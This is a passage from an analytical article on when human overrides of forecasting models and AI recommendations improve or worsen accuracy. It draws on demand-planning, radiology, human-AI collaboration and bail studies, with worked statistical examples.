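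The managers also missed some large errors. Among the forecasts they left alone, the median error was only 13.6%, but the mean was 60.5%. Assuming that sales would match the previous month's would have given a mean error of 37.5% on these products. Some of the very large percentage errors will have come from months with very low sales, but these figures suggest that the managers left alone a number of forecasts that badly needed changing.

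The small improvement in median error from upward adjustments may also be unreliable. The researchers set aside roughly the last fifth of each company's data to test possible remedies. In that later period, upward adjustments by the manufacturers raised the median error from 21.0% to 21.7%. Downward adjustments still helped, though they reduced the median error only slightly, from 19.2% to 18.3%.

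### Would a ban on upward adjustments have helped?

Fildes and Goodwin report that adjustments by the three manufacturers reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. They add that the reduction would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones.

The two numbers seem to have different denominators. Downward adjustments reduced the error from 46.9% to 26.6%, which is 20.3 points, but only on the 3,392 forecasts that managers lowered. The 3.6 is an average over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts:

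$$\frac{3{,}392 \times 20.3 - 4{,}013 \times 10.5}{7{,}405} \approx 3.6.$$

Under a ban, the 4,013 forecasts that managers raised would have kept their original errors, and they still belong in the average. The comparable figure is therefore

$$\frac{3{,}392 \times 20.3}{7{,}405} \approx 9.3.$$

By the study's own numbers, a ban would have raised the gain from 3.6 points to about 9, a large improvement but less than half of the one claimed. Averaged over all forecasts, including those nobody adjusted, the gain would have risen from about 2.5 points to 6.5. The same article estimates that removing half of the wrong-direction upward adjustments would improve accuracy by 7 points, but this too appears to be an average over upward adjustments only.

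Even the 9 points may be an overestimate, because percentage errors favour low forecasts. Suppose the model forecasts 100 units, and a planner raises or lowers the forecast by 50.

| Final forecast | Sales | Change in error, units | Change in error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | −50 | −33 |
| 150 | 50 | +50 | +100 |
| 50 | 50 | −50 | −100 |
| 50 | 150 | +50 | +33 |

A planner who is right half the time neither adds nor subtracts value when error is measured in units, whether the planner raises or lowers forecasts. When error is measured in percentages, the same planner appears to do serious damage by raising forecasts and a lot of good by lowering them.

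Davydenko and Fildes show that the choice of error measure matters in practice. They used a longer record from one of the manufacturers, with 3,394 upward and 1,385 downward adjustments. Measured by mean percentage error, again without the extremes, the upward adjustments raised the error from 31.0% to 40.6%. Measured by their own within-product method, the same adjustments reduced the error by 4%, and downward adjustments reduced it by 29%. Consistent with that measure, 53.5% of upward adjustments and 66.1% of downward ones brought the forecast closer to sales.

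The error measure therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between upward and downward adjustments, but it may explain most of the apparent harm from upward ones. Another measure in the same paper divides each product's average miss by its average sales. By that measure, upward adjustments increased error very slightly, from 0.34 to 0.35 with extremes excluded. The safest conclusion for this company is that raising forecasts had little overall effect on accuracy. Banning upward adjustments would have saved a lot of meeting time, but it might not have improved the forecasts.

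### Small and large adjustments

Fildes and colleagues also split the adjustments at the median size, measured as a share of the original forecast. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the smaller half went in the right direction 55% of the time and the larger half 74%. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%. In the published version, they also report that larger adjustments improved accuracy more on average, while smaller ones often reduced it.

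The researchers treat the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the planner's information was. Fildes and Goodwin explain that people make large changes only for a very good reason, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Small changes are often tweaks by forecasters who want to show they are doing their job, or hedges by people who don't trust what they have heard. Fildes and Goodwin also repeat a consultant's anecdote that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then approve later ones with little scrutiny as they get tired.

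This is plausible, but large adjustments would do better even if everyone's information were equally good. Suppose sales vary randomly around their expected level, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An event will add $\delta$ units, and the planner knows this exactly and raises the forecast by $\delta$. The adjustment will still turn out to be in the wrong direction if bad luck outweighs the event. The probability that it goes in the right direction is

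$$\Phi(\delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 20 units, a planner who correctly adds 5 will be right about the direction 60% of the time, and a planner who correctly adds 20 will be right 84% of the time. These figures are not far from the ones in the study, although both planners here have perfect information about the event.

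The benefit grows faster than the size of the adjustment. The expected reduction in absolute error is roughly $\delta^2/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ when $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. In the example, the 5-unit adjustment reduces the average error by about half a unit and the 20-unit one by about 7.4, so an adjustment four times as large brings about 15 times the benefit. If an organisation's large overrides do better than its small ones, that alone doesn't show that the people making small changes are guessing.

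The same arithmetic applies to the wrong-direction rate. If planners were always right about the event but its effect was only about 0.4 standard deviations, we would still expect a rate of 34%. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how often planners misread the situation, though it is useful for comparing one group of overrides with another.

If small adjustments were mostly noise, cancelling them shouldn't reduce accuracy. Fildes and colleagues tested this by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments in the data they had set aside. For the manufacturers, the mean error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. These means are sensitive to a few extreme cases, and the median error fell from 21.7% to 20.0% for upward adjustments and hardly changed for downward ones. The researchers conclude that preventing small adjustments is unlikely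 to improve accuracy. The argument for dropping them is that they take time, and a change of 3% can't improve a forecast much, however good the reason for it.

The larger the adjustment, the more the final forecast tended to overshoot, which the direction figures don't capture. People who had heard something important were more likely to be right about whether sales would rise or fall, but they were also more likely to exaggerate the change.

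### Why raising forecasts went worse

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to optimism. Forecasters asked to estimate the effect of a sales promotion hear from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing, and overestimate it. They are more realistic when they lower a forecast.

People who generally expect high sales would also lower forecasts too little. The working paper predicted this and reports finding it, but the manufacturers' numbers give it little support. Of their downward adjustments, 47% were too small, while 53% were either too large or in the wrong direction, and the typical forecast ended up slightly low. If optimism is the explanation, it was more specific than a general expectation of high sales. It may have applied mainly to the company's own plans, since promotions were the most important reason for adjusting forecasts in every company except the pharmaceutical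 one.

Incentives are a rival explanation. The forecasters at the pharmaceutical company preferred to forecast too high, although they also called accuracy an important goal. In an MIT thesis, Baker found that people often entered overrides to match the company's financial aspirations, and that these overrides made the forecasts less accurate. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a survey in which 63.9% of forecasters thought that forecasting too low was the more expensive mistake. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study of product managers at a multinational, 92% of whom thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

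Incentives don't always push forecasts upward. In a 1994 survey of American companies, 70.4% of respondents said they preferred to forecast too low, and a British survey found no preference either way. If optimism is to blame for harmful adjustments, upward adjustments should do worse nearly everywhere, but if incentives are to blame, downward adjustments should do worse in companies where forecasters benefit from a low forecast, for example because their bonus depends on beating it. The studies described here mostly report the direction of adjustments without reporting what each forecaster stood to gain, so they can't show which explanation is right.

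Factors other than psychology may explain part of the difference between downward and upward adjustments. The forecasts that managers lowered had a mean error of 46.9% before adjustment, compared with 29.1% for those they raised, so there was more error to remove. Managers also can't lower a forecast below zero, but they can raise it without limit. The average increase was 57.5% of the original forecast, and the average decrease was 21.7%.

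Laboratory experiments help explain the adjustments made without good reason. People who have no extra information still change statistical forecasts, apparently because they see patterns in random variation. In a 1995 experiment that Fildes and colleagues describe, participants kept doing so even while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. But when people have reliable information about a coming event, and the sales history is not so erratic that it hides the event's effect, their adjustments usually help. The companies' data fit this, since adjustments helped more for products with steadier sales.

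Another finding from the four companies suggests that managers were sometimes compensating for a model that was slow to react to recent sales. Adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales reduced the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall. Adjustments against the latest movement made little difference. The researchers guess that the event behind the adjustment had already begun to affect sales. If so, a model that reacted faster to recent data might have captured some of the same benefit without manual adjustment.

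### Other companies and other forecasters

Fildes and colleagues' reanalysis of about 147,000 forecasts is the broadest check on these results, although two of its three authors also worked on the four-company study. It confirms that upward adjustments are more likely to make forecasts worse. Downward adjustments typically helped, especially large ones. The reanalysis found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) gives a large error in the previous forecast as an example of such a cue. That error is a poor reason to change the next forecast unless it reflects a lasting change.

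*Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), an earlier article on the six datasets, notes that they come from different industries. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the work, report that improvements in value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets, and improvements in bias from 37.5% to 77.5%. These are probably the shares of products or forecasts that improved, since an average cut in error of 84% would be extraordinary. If so, adjustments helped in about one case in six in the worst dataset and five in six in the best, which makes the overall figure of just over half a poor prediction for any one company.

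Findings are hard to generalise even within the pharmaceutical industry. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* cites a case study of a pharmaceutical company where adjustments brought slight and often negative benefits. This appears to be the same company as in the four-company study, so it is not independent evidence. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a 2010 study of pharmaceutical data by Syntetos and colleagues, in which adjustments improved accuracy and significantly affected stock and service levels. They also cite Franses and Legerstee, who found that experts at a pharmaceutical company adjusted around 90% of forecasts. In a later paper, Franses and Legerstee concluded that adjusted forecasts were no better than the model's. Davydenko and Fildes object that this conclusion rests on squared percentage errors, which exaggerate extreme cases even more than ordinary percentage errors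 do.

Four studies of a single company, published between 1986 and 1992, found that managers' revisions tended to improve accuracy, sometimes only marginally, but also to introduce bias.

The evidence from macroeconomic forecasting is more favourable. Fildes and colleagues cite three studies from the early 1990s among substantial evidence that economists improve their models' forecasts by adjusting them for special events and for changes the model doesn't include. Several differences could explain why economists would do better than demand planners. An economist may adjust a few dozen series, such as inflation and unemployment, and can spend days on each, while the planners had to get through hundreds of products every month. Economists also rarely have sales targets tied to their forecasts, and the events they adjust for, such as a tax change, are often public and well documented. None of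 the three studies tested these explanations, so it is unclear which matter.

Results also conflict for promotions, the obvious case in which a planner should know more than a simple model. Fahimnia and colleagues summarise a 2013 study of a manufacturer whose managers had the potential to improve promotional forecasts but often made adjustments that were too large. In a later series of experiments, people instead forecast too low for promotions and too high for ordinary periods. Giving them a statistical forecast that already allowed for promotions almost eliminated both biases and cut random error by 20%.

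### What carries over to AI

The models in the four-company study were simple even for their time. They used only a product's own past sales, so a planner who knew the dates of next month's promotion had information that the model lacked but that a company can easily give to a modern one. Fildes and colleagues also describe the methods as far removed from best practice, and nobody had tuned them. On the forecasts that managers later lowered, the software's mean error was 46.9%, while assuming no change from the previous month would have given 41.4%. The managers reduced the error to 26.6%, but about 5 of the 20 points they gained could have come from that crude assumption alone. It would be a mistake to expect a gain of this size from people who are correcting a good model.

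The best test of this comes from a grocery retailer that already used AI. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million forecasts from 2019, one for each product, shop and day. On average, planners' adjustments did not make the forecasts more accurate. The direction of the adjustment still mattered. Large increases were more common and often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer but generally more accurate.

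KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a logistics university's summary of the study, adds that planners changed roughly 5% of the forecasts and that only half of the changes improved them. Planners tended to overcompensate for the weather or a discount that the AI had already taken into account. This error differs from those at the four companies, where a planner who raised a forecast because of a promotion was adding information the software lacked. A planner at the retailer who did the same, with equally accurate knowledge, was counting the promotion twice.

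This also suggests that a large override may not have a good reason behind it. A discount is a good reason to expect higher sales, and a planner can defend it to a senior manager. But it is a good reason to change the forecast only if the model hasn't already fully accounted for it, and the planner may have no way to check.

Two other studies of retailers try to identify when people can still help, and they appear to disagree about uncertainty. In a field experiment reported in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) found that people added most to machine-learning forecasts when the forecast horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to add anything when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved on the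 model when there was little historical data or when uncertainty was high, and did harm when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

The two may use "uncertainty" in different senses. A person can't predict random swings in sales any better than the model can, and in the four-company data, adjustments also helped less on erratic products. But when conditions are uncertain because of a change unlike anything the model has seen, a person who understands the change may have a real advantage. An organisation that wants to know where its overrides help should record the two kinds of uncertainty separately, for instance by logging how variable a product's sales are and how many months of data the model had.

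In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied a multinational retailer's switch from a traditional model to an AI one, using about 575,000 observations, and ran two laboratory experiments. Managers made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, which suggests they notice how good a model is. But they reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecast came from an AI, even if the two systems performed identically. A large adjustment might therefore reflect disappointment with the last forecast rather than strong evidence about the next one, which is one more reason not to treat size as proof of good information.

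Some software now adjusts forecasts too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a large language model to revise a baseline forecast based on context, under constraints and with evidence for each change. *JudgeCast* (2026), another automatic adjustment system, makes some of the same mistakes as managers. It sometimes moves a forecast in the wrong direction, especially when responding to weak signals, and sometimes changes one that was already close. In some of these cases, the evidence available at the time supported the change, but the outcome was unusual. If a program without optimism or office politics also makes wrong-direction adjustments, those factors can't fully explain them.

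Many AI recommendations are not numbers that a reviewer can raise or lower. Overriding a decision to approve or block something still has a direction, though, because it makes the outcome stricter or more lenient. The forecasting record does not show which direction will do better. Planners may have raised forecasts too far because they or their colleagues wanted high sales. Similarly, a loan officer with a lending target might lean towards leniency, and a judge who fears bad press might lean towards strictness. It is reasonable to look hardest at overrides in the direction people have a motive to favor.

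The two directions can also give very different results when people are equally good at both. Suppose a moderation model reviews 1,000 posts. It recommends keeping 800, of which 40 should be removed, and removing 200, of which 80 should be kept. In both groups, moderators override 20% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones.

| Recommendation | Corrections | Harmful overrides | Net effect on right decisions |
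|---|---|---|---|
| Keep (40 of 800 wrong) | 8 | 38 | −30 |
| Remove (80 of 200 wrong) | 16 | 6 | +10 |

In both groups, the moderators are four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Lenient overrides do better only because the model is less reliable when it recommends removal. A manager could misread this table as evidence that the moderators are too strict, or that they have better judgement when they restore a post than when they remove one.

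## Testing whether overrides carry information the AI lacks

Overrides can subtract value on average and still contain useful information. For example, a planner might always know how far off the model's forecast will be, but enter a change three times that size. If the forecast needs to rise by 10 units, the planner raises it by 30, which turns an error of 10 into an error of 20. Banning these overrides would halve the error, but dividing every change by three would eliminate it.

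### How much of an adjustment to keep

For each case, let $a$ be the adjustment (the final forecast minus the recommendation) and $e$ the recommendation's error (the outcome minus the recommendation), which is also the adjustment that would have been exactly right. If an organisation keeps a fraction $k$ of every adjustment, the total squared error is

$$\sum (e-ka)^2 = \sum e^2 - 2k\sum ea + k^2\sum a^2.$$

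This is smallest when $k$ equals

$$b = \frac{\sum ea}{\sum a^2}.$$

Overrides as people made them correspond to $k=1$. They change the total squared error by $(1-2b)\sum a^2$, so they reduce it only if $b$ is greater than one half. If $b$ is between zero and one half, the adjustments contain information but are so large that they increase the error. If $b$ is above one, people adjust too little. If $b$ is negative, outcomes tended to go in the opposite direction from the adjustments.

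For the five overrides in the earlier table of forecasts, $\sum ea$ is 1,812 and $\sum a^2$ is 7,016, so $b$ is about 0.26. The full overrides more than doubled the model's squared error of 2,934. Keeping only 26% of each would have given a squared error of 2,466, which is 16% lower than the model's.

That 16% is too optimistic, because the calculation used the outcomes to choose $b$. On the data used to estimate $b$, this correction can never do worse than the model, even if the adjustments are random numbers. The organisation therefore has to estimate $b$ on past overrides and test it on later ones, and it should do this separately for upward and downward adjustments. In the example, $b$ is −0.04 for the four upward adjustments and 0.80 for the only downward one, so all the apparent information comes from that one override.

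Like value added, $b$ can give planners credit for making up for a model that is always too low. To prevent this, the organisation can include the forecasts that nobody changed and fit

$$e = c + b\,a,$$

where $c$ picks up the model's constant error. If a model is always 5 units too low and a planner adds 5 units to a random half of its forecasts, $c$ is 5 and $b$ falls from 1 to zero.

The one-half rule also works for yes-or-no decisions if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Here $b$ is the share of overrides that were corrections. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, it was 35 out of 80, or 0.44, so the overrides subtracted value. But the recommendations that people overrode were wrong 44% of the time, compared with 7% of those they accepted. The organisation can't keep part of a yes-or-no override, but it could send overridden cases to a second reviewer.

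### Debiasing real adjustments

Fildes and colleagues estimated weights of this kind for the four British-based companies, then tested several corrections on later data they had set aside. One correction, which forecasters call *debiasing*, used the estimated weights, and another halved every adjustment. The errors below are mean percentage errors in the test period.

| Adjustments | Estimated weight | Model alone | As adjusted | Adjustments halved | Debiased |
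|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 0.45 | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 0.99 | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 0.27 | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 0.62 | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

The manufacturers' weight of 0.45 fits the earlier finding that they raised forecasts about twice as far as they should have. Their downward adjustments needed almost no correction, and halving them lost most of the benefit, so a single rule for both directions would have been a mistake.

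Debiasing beat the adjusted forecasts in all four rows, but that is a low bar. Shrinking harmful adjustments towards zero improves the result even if they contain no information at all. The more demanding comparison is with the untouched recommendation. By that standard, the manufacturers' upward adjustments did little: after debiasing, their mean error was slightly worse than the model's, although the median error fell from 21.0% to 18.9%. The retailer's upward adjustments appear to do better, but the correction also cut the model's own forecasts by about 14%, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with the forecasters. (Many of them were also estimating stock needs rather than sales.)

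Another check is whether a better model could have supplied the information in the overrides. When Fildes and colleagues added the previous period's sales and forecast error to the regression, the weight on downward adjustments fell from 0.99 to 0.80 for the manufacturers and from 0.62 to 0.37 for the retailer, so some of what the planners contributed was already in the sales history. The weights on upward adjustments fell less, to 0.42 for the manufacturers and 0.20 for the retailer.

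The 2025 reanalysis of six datasets by Fildes and colleagues also found that debiasing improved adjusted forecasts. This is compatible with its finding only weak evidence that forecasters used information the algorithm lacked, because debiasing can improve forecasts by removing harm the adjustments caused.

An automatic correction may also change the behaviour it corrects. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters may put in less effort, or distort their entries to get around the correction. If planners learn that the system keeps 45% of each change, one who wants to add 20 units can enter 44. If everyone did this, the next estimate of $b$ would be about 0.20, the system would cut adjustments further, and planners would inflate them again. It may be safer to show planners their record of overshooting first, and to keep re-estimating $b$ if the correction becomes automatic.

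### Comparing cases the model cannot tell apart

The regression assumes that information shows up in proportion to the size of an adjustment. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that doesn't need this assumption. It uses pairs of cases whose recorded inputs are identical, so that any model using those inputs must treat them alike. If the expert knows nothing beyond the inputs, it shouldn't matter which of the expert's two judgements goes with which case. The analyst swaps the judgements at random within many pairs, recalculates the total error, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real assignment has a lower error than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert was probably using information the inputs didn't contain.

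Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals' emergency departments. The standard risk score for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine characteristics, such as pulse and haemoglobin. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient then needed an urgent procedure or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back within 30 days.

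The doctors did badly on accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had one of these outcomes, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors admitted 99% of them.

Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. It made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same treatment or had the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra information, the 44 pairs where swapping mattered should have split about evenly between worse and better.

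For example, the doctors may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. If so, the hospital could add that input to the model. The test rules out every algorithm that uses only the same nine inputs, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm that uses a tenth. A pass is evidence that $b$, or its equivalent, is above what chance would produce, but it doesn't show whether $b$ is above one half, so it doesn't mean that the doctors should be free to override the score.

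An analyst can also pair cases by the model's recommendation instead of its inputs. This is easier, and it directly tests whether human judgement adds to that model. But people can then pass the test just by using the same inputs better than the model does, in which case the solution may be to improve the model.

Exact matching becomes impractical when the inputs are long documents or images, because no two cases are the same. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, replaces identical pairs with groups of cases in which no feasible model can predict the outcome much better than chance. If human judgements predict outcomes within such a group, they add something that those models miss. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) builds on this idea by using human input only for the groups where it improves on every feasible model.

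All these tests are harder to interpret when the decision itself changes the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed can more easily get an urgent procedure, so admission could partly cause the event it seems to predict. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decided on procedures, which makes this less of a concern, but they still list such effects as a limitation. *Discretion in the Loop* proves a more general result. Suppose college advisers choose some students for extra meetings, and those students do better than their records suggested. The advisers may have spotted who would benefit, or meetings may help everyone equally. Researchers can't tell which is true from data on students' characteristics, advisers' actions and later results alone, so the study also used advisers' notes on their conversations with students. Demand forecasting mostly avoids this problem,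 since a planner's forecast seldom changes what customers want to buy.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone with relevant knowledge can still make a good recommendation worse if the model has already used that knowledge. The grocery planners made this mistake when they adjusted for a discount that the AI had already taken into account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this *correlation neglect*, which means treating the AI's recommendation as independent of one's own judgment when both rest on some of the same evidence.

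The model divides the evidence into small, equally informative clues. *Information overlap*, written $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses eight clues and the person already has six of them, $\lambda$ is 0.75. A person with correlation neglect counts those six clues twice.

How much this matters depends on the overlap. Measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ that of the person's evidence and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's, and let $T$ be their sum. The expected squared error of a person who neglects the overlap is

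$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

The first term is what the error would be if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Take $\tau_0=\tau_H=1$ and a weak AI with $\tau_A=0.25$. Alone, the person has an expected error of 0.50. With the AI's help it falls to 0.47 if the overlap is a quarter, but rises to 0.52 if the overlap is three quarters. In general, a weak AI makes such a person worse when more than half of its evidence is old news. (This one half has no connection with the one in the override rule.)

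Once an AI is good enough, it does better alone than a person using it, because double counting adds more error than the person's own clues remove. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI. So when a team does worse than its AI, its members may still have useful information that they are combining badly.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, add a second habit to the model: giving the AI too little or too much weight. They tested it with ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from one of two AI models, then answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

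Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help, but they gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. Workers using GPT-4o, the stronger model, were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right 88.4% of the time. Workers using Llama-3.1-8b were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

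Double counting was a minor issue here. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and was highest in maths, at about 20%. The data also rule out the possibility that workers ignored overlap altogether. Even if they had, their distrust of the AI would have protected them. By Kong and colleagues' formula, a weak AI could hurt workers at this level of trust only if the overlap exceeded about 86%.

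Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that settled disagreements between the worker and the AI by choosing whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, even though it used the model's accuracy on each question over as many as 50 attempts, which nobody could know for a new question. The workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, and their overrides of this weaker model apparently contained information that a confidence score didn't capture.

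An easier check is whether people and the AI make different mistakes, which would suggest that people may have information the AI lacks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people judged AI-safety examples with 62.5% accuracy and a model with 65.3%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or the model would have scored about 78%. But this figure is only an upper limit, and it includes lucky guesses, so adding a person who answers at random would also raise it.

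### Radiologists and the AI's second opinion

A person and an AI should share much more information when they look at the same picture. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 227 professional radiologists assessed cases from 324 past patients. The researchers have revised their analysis several times since the first working paper in July 2023. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray, and in some conditions they also saw the AI's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

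The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The five specialists who set the standard for accuracy had also seen the history, which may partly explain this improvement, but the result held under several other ways of setting the standard.

The radiologists' judgements also contained information that the AI's did not. The AI rated a patient with a condition as more likely to have it than a patient without it 85% of the time. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided judgements did so 88% of the time. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists did not achieve this gain in practice because they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and treated it as independent of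 their own.

People can underuse advice and double-count it at the same time. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist studies the X-ray and puts the probability at 40%, then learns that the AI puts it at 30%. Since both have examined the same image, the AI's lower number may be a reason for the radiologist to lower their own estimate a little. A radiologist who treats the AI's number as independent evidence raises their own estimate instead, because 30% is well above the usual 10%.

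The researchers estimate that the AI's prediction pointed such a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, and AI help increased the error there. In another 52.4%, the direction was right but the prediction looked more informative than it was, and the error also rose. In the remaining 25.1%, AI help reduced the error by more than twice the increase in either of the other groups. These effects almost exactly cancel when weighted by frequency, which explains how radiologists could respond to the AI without becoming more accurate.

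To run an analysis like this, an organisation needs to know what people thought before they saw the recommendation. With a log of only the recommendation and the final decision, it can estimate $b$ but can't separate double counting from a lack of information.

### Scoring individuals

All these estimates describe groups, and individuals differ a great deal. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI tool to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the cases it flagged, and others almost none. These rates don't measure accuracy, and ranking people by the average value their overrides add mostly reflects luck when each person has made only a few.

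The usual solution is to pull each person's average towards the group's, and to pull harder when there is less evidence. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the value of a single override, and $\omega$ the standard deviation of people's true long-run averages. For someone with $n$ independent overrides, the estimate is

$$\text{group mean} + \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\omega^2}\,(\text{own average} - \text{group mean}).$$

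Suppose the group mean is −1 unit per override, $\sigma$ is 20 and $\omega$ is 2, so that $\sigma^2/\omega^2$ is 100.

| Planner | Overrides | Own average | Weight on own average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | +8 | 0.09 | −0.2 |
| Ben | 300 | +2 | 0.75 | +1.25 |

Ana has the better record, but Ben's overrides are more likely to help in the long run. If the values roughly follow a normal distribution, the probability is about 89% for Ben and 46% for Ana. This is no reason to think badly of Ana, since ten overrides have raised her estimate from −1.

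The analyst can estimate both standard deviations from the log. The spread of values within each person's overrides gives $\sigma$, and the variation in people's averages beyond what chance alone would produce gives $\omega$. If the averages vary no more than expected by chance, there is no evidence that anyone is better than anyone else, and everyone's estimate should be the group mean.

The count has to be of independent overrides, though. If Ben's 300 overrides were so repetitive that they held only as much information as 50 independent ones, the weight on his own average would fall to a third and his estimate would fall to zero. The group also has to be a fair comparison, so the estimate for a planner who handles only promotions should be pulled towards the average for promotions.

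## Measuring overrides when the decision hides the outcome

Sales figures show whether the planner's forecast or the model's was closer, but a bail decision can hide the outcome needed for such a comparison. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date or committed another crime. A bank that declines a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because the outcome (the "label" that a model tries to predict) is visible only after some decisions. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it is pervasive wherever organisations screen people in or out.

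The missing outcomes are not a random sample either. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data come from the same decision process that the evaluators hope to improve.

In bail, only strict overrides hide the outcome. In a strict override, the judge detains a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing. In a lenient override, the judge releases a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining, so the outcome can be observed as usual. Lending works the same way, with approvals in place of releases.

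### What a naive count leaves out

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but not the same 80.

| Group | Defendants | Would offend if released | Offences on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge releases, algorithm would detain | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge detains, algorithm would release | 10 | 1 | Unknown |
| Both detain | 10 | 5 | Unknown |

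An analyst who evaluates only the overrides with known outcomes will find ten lenient ones. Six of those defendants committed no offence after release, and four did. If wrongly releasing someone is as bad as wrongly detaining someone, the value added is 6 − 4 = +2. But the judge also made ten strict overrides, whose outcomes the analyst can't observe because the defendants were detained. One prevented an offence and the other nine detained someone who would not have committed one, for a value added of 1 − 9 = −8. The true total is −6, so the analyst's +2 overstates the value of the judge's overrides.

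Dividing offences by all the defendants who came before the judge doesn't help, because each extra detention can only lower the resulting rate, whether or not the defendant was dangerous.

The missing outcomes can be estimated from those of similar people, but the estimate can be wrong if the judge knew something the algorithm didn't. Of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, the judge released 70, and 10% of those 70 offended. Applying that rate to the ten whom the judge detained gives one expected offence, which happens to be correct here. But suppose the judge had detained those ten because they had threatened witnesses, which the algorithm didn't know, and six of them would have offended. The court's records would be the same, so the estimate would still be one offence. The strict overrides would actually be worth +2, and the judge's total would be +4.

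Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in their review that the repair ignores anything the judge knew that was not in the data. They add that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) used this method to simulate a sentencing tool in Virginia and acknowledged the limitation. The repair makes the algorithm look better than it is whenever people had good reasons for being strict that the data did not contain.

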